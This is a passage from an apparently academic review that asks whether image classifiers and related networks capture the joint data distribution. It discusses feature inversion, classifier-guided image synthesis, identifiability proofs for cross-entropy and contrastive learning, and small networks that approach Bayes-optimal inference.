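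A more recent system divides the work in the same way. In *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) froze the weights of existing image networks and trained a separate decoder to turn their activations back into pictures. They scored the reconstructions by FID, where lower is better. DINOv2, which learned from images without labels, scored 0.49, and the autoencoder from Stable Diffusion scored 0.62. But when they trained a standard diffusion network to generate new activations for the decoder, the samples were much worse with DINOv2 (an FID of 23.08) than with the Stable Diffusion autoencoder (7.13). They had to redesign the diffusion network to reach 1.51. A masked autoencoder gave the best reconstructions (0.16) but not the best samples. The diffusion network learns the distribution, and the decoder is also trained on photographs, so even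 the reconstructions don't come from the frozen network alone.

### Reconstruction by search

Most classifiers have neither an exact inverse nor a decoder. To reconstruct an image from its activations, researchers can instead start from a grey or noisy image and change its pixels step by step until it produces matching activations. They call this feature inversion.

In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) applied this method to CLIP. CLIP turns each picture or caption into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers, and compares embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Croce and colleagues used an ordinary CLIP network and a robust version, which they made by training the network further on ImageNet photographs so that a faintly altered photograph would get nearly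 the same embedding as ordinary CLIP gave the original.

With the same search procedure, ordinary CLIP produced what looked like noise. Robust CLIP produced recognisable subjects, colours and layouts, sometimes with small details such as text. Croce and colleagues then reconstructed 100 photographs and had several networks compare the results with the originals. DINO, an earlier relative of DINOv2, served as an outside judge:

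| Network used for the search | Similarity according to ordinary CLIP | According to robust CLIP | According to DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 0.99 | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| Robust CLIP | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| DINO | 0.26 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

Ordinary CLIP's reconstructions matched the originals almost perfectly by CLIP's own measure but hardly at all by DINO's. A matching embedding is therefore weak evidence that two pictures look alike. Asperti (2026), in *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space*, found that pictures that look almost the same can also have embeddings that are far apart. He changed the pixels of AI-generated paintings by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, which people could barely see, and this moved their embeddings a long way along the main directions in which his collection of paintings varied.

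*Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) describes a similar contrast in image classifiers. When the search started from a different photograph, the final image resembled the target if the network was robust, but with a standard network it often still looked like the starting photograph, even though its activations had moved towards the target's.

### Climbing a class score

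Synthesis uses the same kind of search, but to raise a class score instead of to match target activations. At each step, a program computes the slope of the score with respect to every pixel value and changes each value slightly in the direction that raises the score. Srinivas and Fleuret used this method, called activation maximisation, in their GAN-test.

Ordinary networks tend to produce noise partly because many tiny changes to an image can add up to a large change in the score. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the score had a slope of either 0.01 or −0.01 for each value, changing every value by 0.01 in the right direction would raise the score by about 15. That is enough to overturn most classifications, but the change to the image would look like faint static. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, suspect that the architecture contributes,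 because layers that skip or pool positions leave checkerboard patterns in the slope, but they say that nobody fully understands where the noise comes from.

Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, explain what activation maximisation lacks by comparing it with sampling. By Bayes' rule, log p(x|y) is log p(x) plus log p(y|x), minus a term that doesn't depend on the image. A Langevin sampler for images of class y therefore repeats the step

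new x = x + ε₁ ∇ log p(x) + ε₂ ∇ log p(y|x) + noise

where ε₁ and ε₂ are step sizes. The p(x) term pulls the image towards real photographs of any kind, and the p(y|x) term pulls it towards the chosen class. Plain activation maximisation sets ε₁ and the noise to zero. A classifier's answers supply only the remaining term, so the search has nothing to keep it near real photographs and no reason to visit different kinds of photograph in proportion.

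Nguyen and colleagues estimated the missing term, ∇ log p(x), with a denoising autoencoder, a network trained to remove random noise from its input. If the noise has variance σ², the term is approximately (cleaned image − x)/σ². The autoencoder and the classifier together form a generative model with the same structure as model D, in which the classifier supplies only p(y|x). The method worked poorly on pixels, so in their better versions they searched the inputs of a generator network that turns abstract features into pictures.

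Their experiments also show how high-scoring images can differ from typical ones. One of their earlier methods used the generator without noise and with only a crude prior over its inputs. For the class "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, it kept producing close-ups of a single plant against a green background. These pictures resembled the nine training photographs with the highest scores for the class, but randomly selected cardoon photographs varied much more.

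### Robust classifiers as image makers

Adversarial training makes a classifier's score less sensitive to small changes to a photograph, such as faint static, so a search for a higher score has to make larger changes, which people are more likely to see. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used adversarial training on an ordinary ResNet-50 architecture and showed that the resulting pictures can be quite realistic.

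They needed different starting points to get different pictures. For each class, they fitted a normal distribution to the real images of that class and drew a starting image from it. They then changed the image in 60 steps to raise the network's confidence in the class. On ImageNet, they limited the final image's distance from the starting one to 40, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this allows a typical change of about 0.1 per value. The starting image, which carries the average colours and coarse layout of real photographs, therefore probably accounts for much of the final picture.

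Santurkar and colleagues evaluated the pictures with the Inception Score, which is high when a separate classifier is confident about each picture and the pictures cover many classes evenly. Their ImageNet pictures scored 259.0, against 233.1 for BigGAN, a leading generator of the time, and 331.9 for real photographs. That score is surprising for a network that classified only 45 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly. But the pictures were much worse than BigGAN's by FID, where lower is better, at 36.0 against 7.4. On CIFAR-10 they scored below BigGAN even on the Inception Score, at 7.5 against 9.2.

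Santurkar and colleagues explain the conflict by noting that their pictures are in effect adversarial examples, which often work on other classifiers too. The classifier behind the Inception Score may therefore be more confident than the quality of the pictures justifies. FID is closer to a test of sampling, because it compares the spread of the features as well as their average. But even with FID, the network did not supply the variety of the starting images or the mix of classes. For the Inception Score, they generated the same number of pictures for every class.

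Another of their experiments suggests that the network mainly stores what separates the classes. They trained robust classifiers to tell horses from zebras and used them to turn one animal into the other. This often worked, adding or removing stripes. However, one version appeared to associate horses with blue sky and failed to turn zebras into plausible horses.

Robust training may still teach a network something about where photographs lie in the space of possible images. *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* relates the quality of generated pictures to the joint energy of an image and its label. Near a photograph, a robust classifier's energy was lowest slightly away from the photograph. When the attacks used in training raised this energy directly, the photograph ended up at the lowest point and the generated pictures improved. This is some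 evidence of emergent capture, but only of the area around each photograph, not of how common different kinds of photograph are.

### Direct Ascent Synthesis

In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) produced recognisable pictures from CLIP networks that had not been robustly trained. They concluded that "discriminative models inherently contain powerful generative capabilities".

Their method raises the cosine similarity between the embedding of an image and that of a caption. Instead of adjusting the pixels directly, it builds the image from components at many resolutions:

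image = ½ + ½ tanh(sum of all components, each enlarged to 224 × 224)

The smallest component is a single coloured pixel that tints the whole picture, and the largest has a separate value for every pixel. The tanh function keeps the result between 0 and 1. The program adjusts all the components together for 100 steps. At each step it averages the slopes over three CLIP networks and 32 copies of the image, each shifted by up to 56 pixels and with random noise added.

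For example, if two neighbouring pixels have slopes of 3 and −1 and we ignore the tanh, ordinary ascent with a step size of 0.1 changes them by 0.3 and −0.1, which increases the contrast between them. A coarse component that covers both pixels has a slope of 2, the sum of theirs, so adding it raises each pixel by a further 0.2. Both pixels then get brighter, by 0.5 and 0.1 in total. Slopes add up in the coarse components when they agree across a wide area and cancel when they alternate from pixel to pixel.

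The components change the path the search takes, but they don't rule out any image, because the largest one could produce static by itself. Olah and colleagues had made the same observation about other ways of representing an image. These change which direction is steepest and how quickly the search moves, but not which images score highest. Stopping after 100 steps may therefore help keep the pictures natural.

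Fort and Whitaker show 18 pictures made from varied captions, along with national flags, a filled-in city skyline and pictures edited to add snow or a volcano. Many of these pictures relied on extra captions. One, "Optical Character Recognition", had a negative weight to stop CLIP from writing the caption into the image, and another was meant to add ray tracing and volumetric lighting. Fort and Whitaker also reconstructed images from embeddings that reduce each image's 150,528 values to 512. The reconstructions kept the main objects, colours and layout but varied in detail.

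The only numerical measure of naturalness they report is the power spectrum, which shows how much of a picture's variation is coarse and how much is fine. In natural images, power falls with roughly the square of the frequency, and their pictures had the same slope, but the components alone could produce it. Adding equally strong random noise at resolutions of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on gives roughly this slope without any network, because each doubling spreads the same amount of variation over four times as many frequencies.

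### How much comes from the network?

Olah and colleagues arrange these methods by how much structure the researcher imposes on the image. At one end is unrestricted ascent, which produces noise. At the other is a search through a collection of real photographs for the one with the highest score. That search would return a good picture of a volcano, but the network would only have chosen it. They warn that with strong priors, which fall between these extremes, it may be unclear what came from the network and what came from the prior.

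Fort and Whitaker tested the prior by removing parts of it while keeping the CLIP networks the same. Direct ascent on the pixels gave noise. Adding the shifts, the random noise and the group of three networks gave some structure but no coherent picture. The full method, which also includes the resolution components, gave a clear picture. They show this comparison for a single example and write that neither the augmentations nor the components are enough alone. Using three networks instead of one helped only slightly. So the natural look of these pictures depends heavily on the prior.

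The content has to come from the network, since the components and shifts are the same for every caption and contain nothing about volcanoes or the Swiss flag. Fort and Whitaker also report that some CLIP networks worked particularly badly for no obvious reason, so the prior can't produce good pictures with just any network. In a better controlled comparison, Croce and colleagues made pictures from captions with ordinary and robust CLIP, using 32 altered copies of the image at each step but no resolution components. Ordinary CLIP now gave interpretable pictures, while the robust networks gave clearer ones with much less fine noise. Since the prior was the same for both, this difference came from the networks, and robust training replaced part of what a researcher would otherwise do by hand.

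These results support a narrower claim than Fort and Whitaker's. CLIP's weights contain a lot of information about what particular things look like, and a suitable search can use it to produce a picture. But a network needs much of this information to recognise those things, so its presence isn't strong evidence that the network also captured p(x).

CLIP's training objective gives a further reason for doubt. CLIP learns to pick the right caption for a picture, and the right picture for a caption, from a batch of candidates. The ideal score for this task is, up to a constant,

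log [p(x|caption) / p(x)]

This score measures how many times more common a picture is with the caption than in general. Searching for the highest score therefore favours pictures that are distinctive of the caption, even if few pictures with that caption look like them.

Fort and Whitaker show four pictures for each of two captions, an eruption in Iceland and a winter night in Cambridge, and judge by eye that the pictures vary naturally. They don't measure diversity or proportions. The random starting points and augmentations could produce such variation even if it didn't match the variation among real photographs.

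Researchers could separate the network's contribution from the prior's by testing untrained, ordinary and robust networks with each part of the prior, over many captions. People or an unrelated network would have to judge the pictures, since the network that guided the search would give high scores even to noise that the search produced. Running the search for much longer would also help, because a working sampler keeps producing good and varied pictures, whereas a search that depends on stopping early should get worse.

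Testing whether a network has captured the distribution requires data with known proportions. Researchers could train one network on photographs like those in World 1 and another on photographs like those in World 2, since the right answers are the same in both worlds. They would then make many pictures of teddies with each network, using the same starting images and the same prior. If the networks had captured the distributions, about 80 per cent of the teddies from the first and 97 per cent of those from the second would be small. If they had learned only the answers, the share of small teddies should be about the same for both.

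## Classifiers that recover the hidden factors behind their data

When a search guided by a classifier produces a recognisable picture, it is unclear how much came from the classifier and how much from the search. A mathematical proof avoids this problem by starting from a full description of how the data arise and deriving what the best possible classifier must contain. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues, 2024) proves that, under certain assumptions about how the data arise, a network that minimises cross-entropy on class labels represents the hidden variables behind its images up to a linear transformation. The training data don't list these variables or their values.

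Results of this kind are about identifiability. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data would determine it. For example, a viewer who learns only p(z|x) can't identify the joint distribution, since World 1 and World 2 share that conditional. Hidden variables are identifiable up to a linear transformation if the activations of every optimal network are an invertible linear function of them.

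### The assumed world

In the theorem, the hidden variables of an image form a list of d numbers, z, with length 1, so z is a point on a sphere. Each class y has a fixed vector v_y on the same sphere, and all classes are equally common. Within a class, the density of z is

p(z|y) ∝ exp(κ v_y · z)

This is a von Mises-Fisher distribution, roughly a normal distribution confined to a sphere. Its density is highest at v_y, and a larger κ makes the cluster tighter. A function g then turns z into an image, x = g(z).

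The result relies heavily on two further assumptions. The function g must be continuous and injective, meaning that different values of z never give the same image. Injectivity fails if a distant real bear and a nearby teddy bear can look exactly alike. The differences between the class vectors must also span all d dimensions, which requires at least d + 1 classes.

The network's last hidden layer computes d activations, h(x). Its final layer has a weight vector w_y for each class y and computes the logits w_y · h(x).

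### Why the best classifier recovers z

Cross-entropy is lowest when the network's probabilities equal the true p(y|x). Since the image determines z and the classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

p(y|x) = exp(κ v_y · z) / Σ exp(κ v_y′ · z)

This has the same form as the network's softmax. Dividing the probabilities of two classes cancels the sums, and taking logarithms leaves

(w_y − w_y′) · h(x) = κ (v_y − v_y′) · z

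There is one such equation for every pair of classes. If two different values of z gave the same activations, the left-hand sides would match, so the right-hand sides would have to match too. They can't, because the differences between class vectors cover every direction. The network therefore maps different values of z to different activations. A theorem from topology then shows that the activations must spread over all d dimensions, so the equations' only solutions have the form h(x) = Mz for an invertible matrix M. A flexible enough network can reach such a solution because g has a continuous inverse on the images it produces.

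In an example with d = 2 and κ = 2, three classes lie on a circle at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). An image with z = (0.6, 0.8) belongs to the three classes with probabilities of about 59, 39 and 2 per cent. The log odds of the first class are 0.41 against the second and 3.19 against the third. With these class vectors, the two log odds add up to 6z₁, so z₁ is 3.6/6 = 0.6. Their difference is 3.46z₂, which gives z₂ = 0.8.

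An optimal network might store z as

h₁ = 2z₁ + z₂ = 2.0 and h₂ = z₁ − z₂ = −0.2

A linear probe can recover both hidden variables, since z₁ = (h₁ + h₂)/3 and z₂ = (h₁ − 2h₂)/3, although neither activation is itself a hidden variable. The theorem rules out a network that stores, for example, only the cube of z₁, from which a linear probe couldn't recover z₁.

In the example, anyone who knew the class vectors and κ could calculate z from the correct class probabilities alone. Under the assumptions, these probabilities depend on every hidden variable, so a network that gets them right must contain information about all of the variables. By the theorem, the last hidden layer also represents the variables linearly.

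### Simulated data

Reizinger and colleagues first built worlds that matched their assumptions, with a random invertible network as g. They trained a classifier, fitted a linear map from its activations to the true z and measured R², the share of the variation in z that the map explains on new data:

| Simulated world | R² (%) |
|---|---|
| 5 hidden dimensions, 100 classes, κ = 10 | 99.8 |
| 10 hidden dimensions | 97.2 |
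| 20 hidden dimensions | 82.1 |
| 10 classes | 97.5 |
| κ = 50 | 65.5 |
| Normal distribution within classes | 99.6 |
| Laplace distribution within classes | 85.4 |

Each row after the first changes one feature of the world in the first row. Only the last two rows, which use the normal and Laplace distributions, violate the assumptions. The normal distribution barely hurt recovery. The Laplace distribution hurt it more, which Reizinger and colleagues attribute to its heavier tails.

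The worst result, at κ = 50, occurs in a setting that the theorem covers. Reizinger and colleagues explain that when clusters are tight, a network can almost solve the task with coarse features, and the training signal is then too weak to refine them. In the circle example, κ = 50 would lower the probability of the second class from 39 per cent to about 3 in 100,000. That probability still carries information about z, but estimating it accurately barely reduces the loss.

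They also tested labels that mean nothing to people. In one test, each of 1,000 training examples had its own number as a label, shared only with variants drawn from the same cluster. R² was still 99.0 per cent in five dimensions. In another, replacing up to 80 per cent of the class labels at random had little effect on the recovery of z, but replacing all of them reduced it substantially. They conclude that an almost arbitrary classification task is enough, but the labels still have to depend on z.

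Their explanation of the noise result is doubtful. They argue that noise spread evenly over the labels shouldn't change the optimal logits, but in the circle example, 80 per cent noise turns probabilities of 59, 39 and 2 per cent into about 38, 34 and 27. The log odds of the first class against the third shrink to a ninth of their value, but those against the second shrink to about a quarter. The log odds are then no longer linear in z, so the theorem doesn't cover this case and the robustness needs another explanation.

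### Rendered objects and photographs

The second group of experiments used DisLib, a collection of datasets that show objects with known properties. Reizinger and colleagues trained networks to name the category of the object, then used linear probes to predict its other properties. The table gives the correlation between predicted and true values for some of them:

| Dataset and property | From raw pixels | From a simple three-layer network | From a ResNet-18 |
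|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, horizontal position | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| dSprites, size | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Shapes 3D, size | 0.21 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| MPI 3D (real photographs), vertical position | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Cars 3D, elevation | 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| smallNORB, elevation | 0.15 | 0.83 | 0.79 |

These scores are high, but they don't follow from the theorem, which assumes that every hidden variable affects the right answer. The category in dSprites is one of three shapes, and every shape appears at every position and size, so position and size don't affect the right answer. Three classes also give only two independent log odds, so the labels can fix at most two directions in the activations.

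Something else, such as the architecture or the way training proceeds, must have kept position and size readable, so the result may be evidence of emergent capture. But the comparison with raw pixels doesn't show that training put the information into linear form, because an untrained ResNet-18 might also make an object's size easier to read than it is in raw pixels. The DisLib experiments don't include an untrained ResNet-18.

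The third group, which did include untrained networks, used ImageNet-X, a set of ImageNet photographs in which people have marked whether properties such as pose, brightness or texture are unusual for the class. Reizinger and colleagues took a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, both trained as ordinary ImageNet classifiers, and tried to predict 17 of these marks from the last hidden layer. They balanced the data so that guessing would be right half the time. Most of the marks could be predicted significantly better than chance. Some, such as whether a photograph was darker or brighter than usual, could also be predicted from untrained networks or from the pixels. Reizinger and colleagues acknowledge that the marks are probably not the true hidden variables, so the experiment shows that some properties are linearly readable but doesn't test whether the network has inverted g.

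### From an inverse to a joint distribution

A network that satisfies the theorem can infer z from an image, up to the matrix M. A generative model would also need the prior and the likelihood.

The network doesn't contain the prior, p(z). Suppose all images from one region of the sphere become ten times rarer, whatever their class. The probabilities p(y|z) don't change, so the same network is still optimal, just as the same answers were right in both bear worlds. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) confirms this with a version of the theorem that makes an assumption about p(y|z) but allows any p(z).

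Under the original assumptions, the classifier can still appear to contain the prior. One version of the theorem constrains the activations and weight vectors to length 1, so the logits equal κ v_y · z and the sum of their exponentials is proportional to p(z). The log-sum-exp of the logits, which Grathwohl and colleagues interpret as a log density, would therefore be correct up to a constant, but only because the theorem assumes equally common classes with von Mises-Fisher clusters. If one region became rarer, the log-sum-exp would stay the same and be wrong. In an ordinary classifier, whose weights can have any length, adding the same vector to every w_y would also change the log-sum-exp without changing any of the classifier's answers.

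The likelihood, p(x|z), is simple in this setting because each z produces exactly one image, g(z). Searching for an x whose activations match Mz may not recover that image, because the theorem determines the activations only for images that g can produce. For other arrangements of pixels, the network can output anything, as long as its output varies continuously, so static may have the same activations as a photograph. Croce and colleagues encountered this problem when they reconstructed photographs from ordinary CLIP. To generate images, someone would have to supply both a prior and a decoder.

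In the theorem, "invert the data generating process" therefore means mapping images to their causes. It doesn't imply that the classifier can generate images from those causes.

### The earlier theorem on contrastive learning

Three years earlier, Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, proved a similar result for networks trained without labels. A contrastive encoder compares the inner products of activations to pick out a related image, such as another crop of the same photograph, from many unrelated ones. The theorem assumes that z is spread evenly over the sphere and that the hidden variables of the related image, z̃, have a density proportional to exp(κ z · z̃).

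The proof has three steps. First, as the number of unrelated images grows, the training loss approaches the cross-entropy between the true p(z̃|z) and the distribution the encoder implies. Second, the two distributions match at the minimum, so the encoder preserves the inner product of every pair of points up to a constant factor. Third, any map of the sphere that does this must be a rotation or reflection, possibly with a change of scale. The encoder therefore recovers the angles between hidden states, which the matrix M in an ordinary classifier can distort.

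Reizinger and colleagues extended this result to classification by replacing the second image's activations with a learned weight vector for each label. This let them assume that the hidden factors are clustered rather than evenly spread.

The contrastive theorem assumes that related images can differ in every hidden variable, but real crops and colour changes never turn a car into a horse. Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues (2026), in *The Loss Is Not Enough*, prove that when the pairs vary only some of the variables, an encoder that distorts the hidden space can reach a lower loss than any encoder that preserves it. They corrected the loss so that an encoder that preserves the space is one of the best solutions, but not the only one. Which of these encoders training produces then depends on the architecture, and their experiments on CIFAR-10 are consistent with this.

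Here too, an encoder can be faithful without the model having learned a prior. *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning via Latent Distribution Matching* (2026) shows that, for a class of predictive models, recovering the hidden variables requires matching only their conditional distribution, and the marginal can remain unconstrained.

### Near the optimum

The theorem applies to a network that has reached the lowest possible loss. Real training only gets close, which may not be enough. If two networks have enough varied classes and give exactly the same probabilities for every input, their activations are linear transformations of each other. But *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) shows that the activations can be almost unrelated when the probabilities are only nearly the same.

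The proof constructs two networks that arrange the same clusters of images in different orders. As the weight vectors get longer, both networks assign higher probability to the same answers. When the length rose from 3 to 18 in a simulation, the divergence between their outputs fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but a measure of how well a linear map relates their activations (1 is a perfect match) stayed at about 0.001. As at κ = 50, the arrangement affects only the tiny probabilities of wrong answers, which barely change the loss.

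Nielsen and colleagues found something similar in ResNet-18 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 with only two activations in the last hidden layer. Two of them had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but one placed trucks between cars and ships and the other placed them between cars and horses. The linear match between the two was 0.55. These networks also gave noticeably different probabilities, so the result shows that networks with nearly equal losses can have dissimilar activations, but it doesn't show this for networks with nearly equal outputs. On artificial data, wider networks agreed more closely, so the problem may be smaller in large models. Nielsen and colleagues say the theorem of Reizinger and colleagues may need further assumptions to hold in practice.

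Long training may even remove information that the theorem says a network must keep. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) reports that the last-layer activations of training images from the same class draw together as training continues. If they met at a single point, the differences between two photographs of dogs would be lost, although the theorem requires the network to preserve them. The conflict arises because the theorem assumes overlapping classes, so an image's exact position affects its class probabilities. A training photograph usually has only one label, and a network can lower its loss by becoming ever more certain of it. Practical networks typically don't collapse completely, according to Tirer, Huang and Niles-Weed's *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (2022), so some of the variation survives.

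### Which assumptions can go

Zhou and Klindt relax several of the other conditions. Their version doesn't need a sphere, and they argue that unequal class frequencies only add a constant to each logit. It does need log odds that are linear in the hidden variables and a last hidden layer with at least as many dimensions as the labels depend on. With fewer dimensions, the best network generally distorts the hidden variables. In a simulation with eight relevant dimensions, a nonlinear encoder beat a linear one when the layer had two, four or six units, and both fitted the labels almost perfectly with eight or ten.

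Their version also explicitly covers hidden variables that don't affect the label. The activations are a linear function of the relevant variables plus a remainder that has no effect on the final layer's output. This remainder can be anything, so it could include the position of a dSprites shape.

Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) separate two claims in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*. Statistical identifiability means that repeated training gives the same representation, up to a simple transformation. Structural identifiability means that this representation matches the true hidden variables. Researchers can check the first by training a network twice. Reizinger and colleagues prove the second, but their proof relies on assumptions about the source of the data. Nelson and colleagues point out that nobody can verify such an assumption in the contrastive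 theorem without access to the true variables. The same seems true of the assumption that the data form von Mises-Fisher clusters. Agreement between networks therefore does not show that they have found the true variables, since they could all share the same distortion.

### Reading linear features

Many interpretability methods rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent meaningful features as directions in their activations. The theorem gives a reason why this might be true of a classifier's last hidden layer. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) argue that such a claim is well defined only once the model, the place in it, the feature and the data are specified. The theorem is unusually clear on all four, but it doesn't cover a readable feature found in a middle layer of a photograph classifier.

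Being linear "up to M" also leaves more open than it may seem. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a family of claims, including one about decoding a feature and another about shifting it, which behave differently when the representation changes. The circle example shows the difference. A probe reads z₁ as (h₁ + h₂)/3, so its weights point along (1, 1). But raising z₁ by one unit moves the activations by (2, 1). If someone tried to raise z₁ by pushing the activations along the probe's direction, a step of (1, 1) would raise z₁ by 2/3 and also lower z₂ by 1/3. (This ignores the requirement that z stay on the circle.)

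A linear probe can also miss information. Zhou and Klindt study the case where only a few of the hidden variables z are active in any one image, and the labels depend on fewer combinations of these variables than there are variables. An ordinary linear decoder then recovers only part of z. Under certain conditions, a decoder that searches for the solution with the fewest active variables can recover all of z, and in their simulations it came close. They propose this as an explanation for the success of sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that are rarely active.

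### Readable but unused

In *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, Sevetlidis (2026) proves that a readable feature need not affect a network's answer. Suppose we add an activation to any network to record some property of the input, such as the background colour, and give it a weight of zero in the final layer. A probe can then read the background colour perfectly, but the network answers every input as before, so no test of its answers could reveal the addition. Ruling out such cases requires either restricting the network, for example with a narrow layer that has no room for extra information, or looking inside it.

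Under the theorem's assumptions, everything a probe can read from the last hidden layer also affects the output. The layer has exactly d activations, and the differences between the weight vectors span all d dimensions, so changing the activations in any direction changes some class probability.

Real classifiers often have more activations in their last hidden layer than they need to determine the class probabilities. The ResNet-50 that Reizinger and colleagues probed has 2,048 activations in that layer and 1,000 classes. The class probabilities depend only on differences between logits, and 1,000 classes have 999 independent differences, so at least 1,049 directions in the layer have no effect on the probabilities. In the dSprites networks, with 512 activations and three shapes, at least 510 directions have no effect. A probe that finds an object's position in that layer may be reading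 it entirely from directions that don't affect the output.

Researchers could check this by removing the ignored directions before fitting the probe, which requires only the final layer's weights. If the position is no longer readable, the final layer wasn't using it, although earlier layers may have. If it is still readable, the final layer responds to the activations that carry it, but perhaps too weakly to change any answer. Measuring the effect on answers requires an intervention.

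## Networks trained only on answers or actions

The theorem of Reizinger and colleagues describes the best possible classifier in an idealised world, and even that classifier doesn't record how common each hidden state is. Peters and colleagues raise the bolder possibility that a recurrent network trained only to name objects might still come to encode aspects of the joint distribution. Such a network feeds its activations back into itself and so works on an image in several steps. In principle, it could even learn to perform inference with a generative model. Given a photograph of a dog half hidden by a fence, it might guess what the object is, work out what the hidden half should look like and check the guess against the visible parts, perhaps filling in hidden contours as visual cortex does.

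Peters and colleagues present this as conceivable, not as a finding. The claim about information is also weaker than the claim about inference, since a network could encode how common dogs are without any component that works as a prior. No direct test of either claim has been found, even among papers from 2025 and 2026. The closest experiments use simpler tasks, for which researchers can calculate the best possible answer and compare the network's answer with it.

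### Probabilities from feedback without probabilities

Orhan and Ma (2017), in *Efficient probabilistic inference in generic neural networks trained with non-probabilistic feedback*, trained small networks on nine tasks that researchers use to study perception. Two were combinations of simpler tasks. The other seven were:

| Task | What the network has to work out |
|---|---|
| Cue combination | A quantity, from two noisy readings of it |
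| Coordinate transformation | An object's position relative to the head, from its position relative to the eyes and the direction of the eyes |
| Kalman filtering | The current value of a drifting signal, from noisy readings over time |
| Binary categorisation | Which of two categories a noisy stimulus belongs to |
| Stimulus demixing | Which sources are present in a mixture |
| Causal inference | Whether two readings have the same cause |
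| Visual search | Whether a target is present among varied distractors |

The inputs came from simulated neurons that fired at random around an average rate, and stronger firing meant more reliable evidence. After each trial, the network received the true value or the correct category as feedback, but never a probability.

A network can still learn probabilities from such feedback, because the answer that minimises the average error is a probability or an average. Suppose a teacher marks every small image in World 1 as 1 if it shows a teddy and 0 if it shows a real bear. A network that always answers q has an average squared error of 0.8(1 − q)² + 0.2q², which is lowest at q = 0.8. With enough data and hidden units, the network should therefore approach p(z|x), or its mean if z is continuous. The experiments tested whether small networks could do this with a realistic amount of training.

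Orhan and Ma's trained networks came close to the Bayesian optimum on all the tasks with 200 hidden units. Orhan and Ma measured how many hidden units a network needed to get within 10 per cent of the optimum, or 15 per cent for visual search. On the task where this requirement grew fastest, doubling the number of input neurons raised it by about half. Earlier researchers had built networks by hand to carry out the multiplications and divisions in the Bayesian formulas, and for most tasks the size of those networks grew at least with the square of the number of inputs. The trained networks evidently used a more efficient method to reach the same answers.

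In cue combination, the best estimate weights each reading by its reliability. If one reading is 10 with a reliability of 25 and the other is 16 with a reliability of 5, the estimate is (25 × 10 + 5 × 16)/30 = 11. Equal weights would give 13. Orhan and Ma trained one network on 50 examples in which both readings had a reliability of 5 or both had a reliability of 25, so the right weights were always equal. They then tested it on all combinations of 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25. Its error was 10.9 per cent above the optimum, and it correctly gave more weight to the more reliable reading, which its training had never required.

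The format of the input helps to explain this. When the readings are reliable enough, the best estimate is roughly the centre of the summed activity of the two groups of neurons. A more reliable group fires more, so it counts for more in the sum. A network that learns to add the groups will therefore weight them correctly without representing reliability as a separate quantity. Orhan and Ma themselves attribute the result partly to the right answer staying the same when both groups fire more strongly, and partly to how the architecture tends to extrapolate.

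Orhan and Ma also tested whether the networks encoded how uncertain an estimate was, which the training didn't require. They trained a network on two readings, froze its hidden layer, and connected that layer to a new network that received a third reading. They then trained only the new part. To weight the third reading correctly, the combined network needs the combined reliability of the first two, which it can get only from the frozen layer. It performed close to the optimum, so the frozen layer contained the spread of p(z|x) as well as the mean. The spread is still information about the conditional distribution, and the firing rates in the input already carried it. Orhan and Ma expect most networks to preserve such information, because even a small number of random combinations of the inputs tends to preserve it. Training the hidden layer mattered more for the answers themselves. When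 they left that layer random and trained only the output, the error in cue combination was more than twice the optimum.

The drifting-signal task comes closest to the conjecture of Peters and colleagues because it requires a recurrent network. At each step the hidden signal keeps 90 per cent of its value and gains random noise with a variance of 1. If the last estimate was 10, with a variance of 1, the best prediction for the next step is 9, with a variance of 0.81 + 1 = 1.81. A new reading of 12 with the same variance as the prediction moves the estimate halfway, to 10.5, while a reading with a third of that variance moves it three quarters of the way, to 11.25. As Orhan and Ma point out, a network that does this well must carry its uncertainty from one step to the next. Its weights must also reflect how the signal tends to move, which is part of p(z). But the right answers also depend on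 p(z), so training on them would produce such weights whether or not the network stored p(z) in a form it could use for anything else.

### Comparing a network's memory with an ideal one

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) looked inside recurrent networks more directly in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*. They used meta-training, in which a network goes through many short episodes, each with a new hidden setting, and so learns how to learn within an episode. They used ten prediction tasks and four slot-machine tasks, with 20 steps per episode. In one prediction task, each episode has a coin with an unknown bias, and the network predicts the next toss from the previous ones. In one slot-machine task, the network chooses repeatedly between two machines with unknown payouts.

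For each task they could calculate a Bayes-optimal agent, which does as well as possible on average given the prior over hidden settings. If every bias of the coin is equally likely, this agent predicts heads with probability

(heads so far + 1) / (tosses so far + 2)

After heads, tails, heads, the prediction is 3/5. The agent needs to remember only the two counts, since the order of the tosses doesn't matter.

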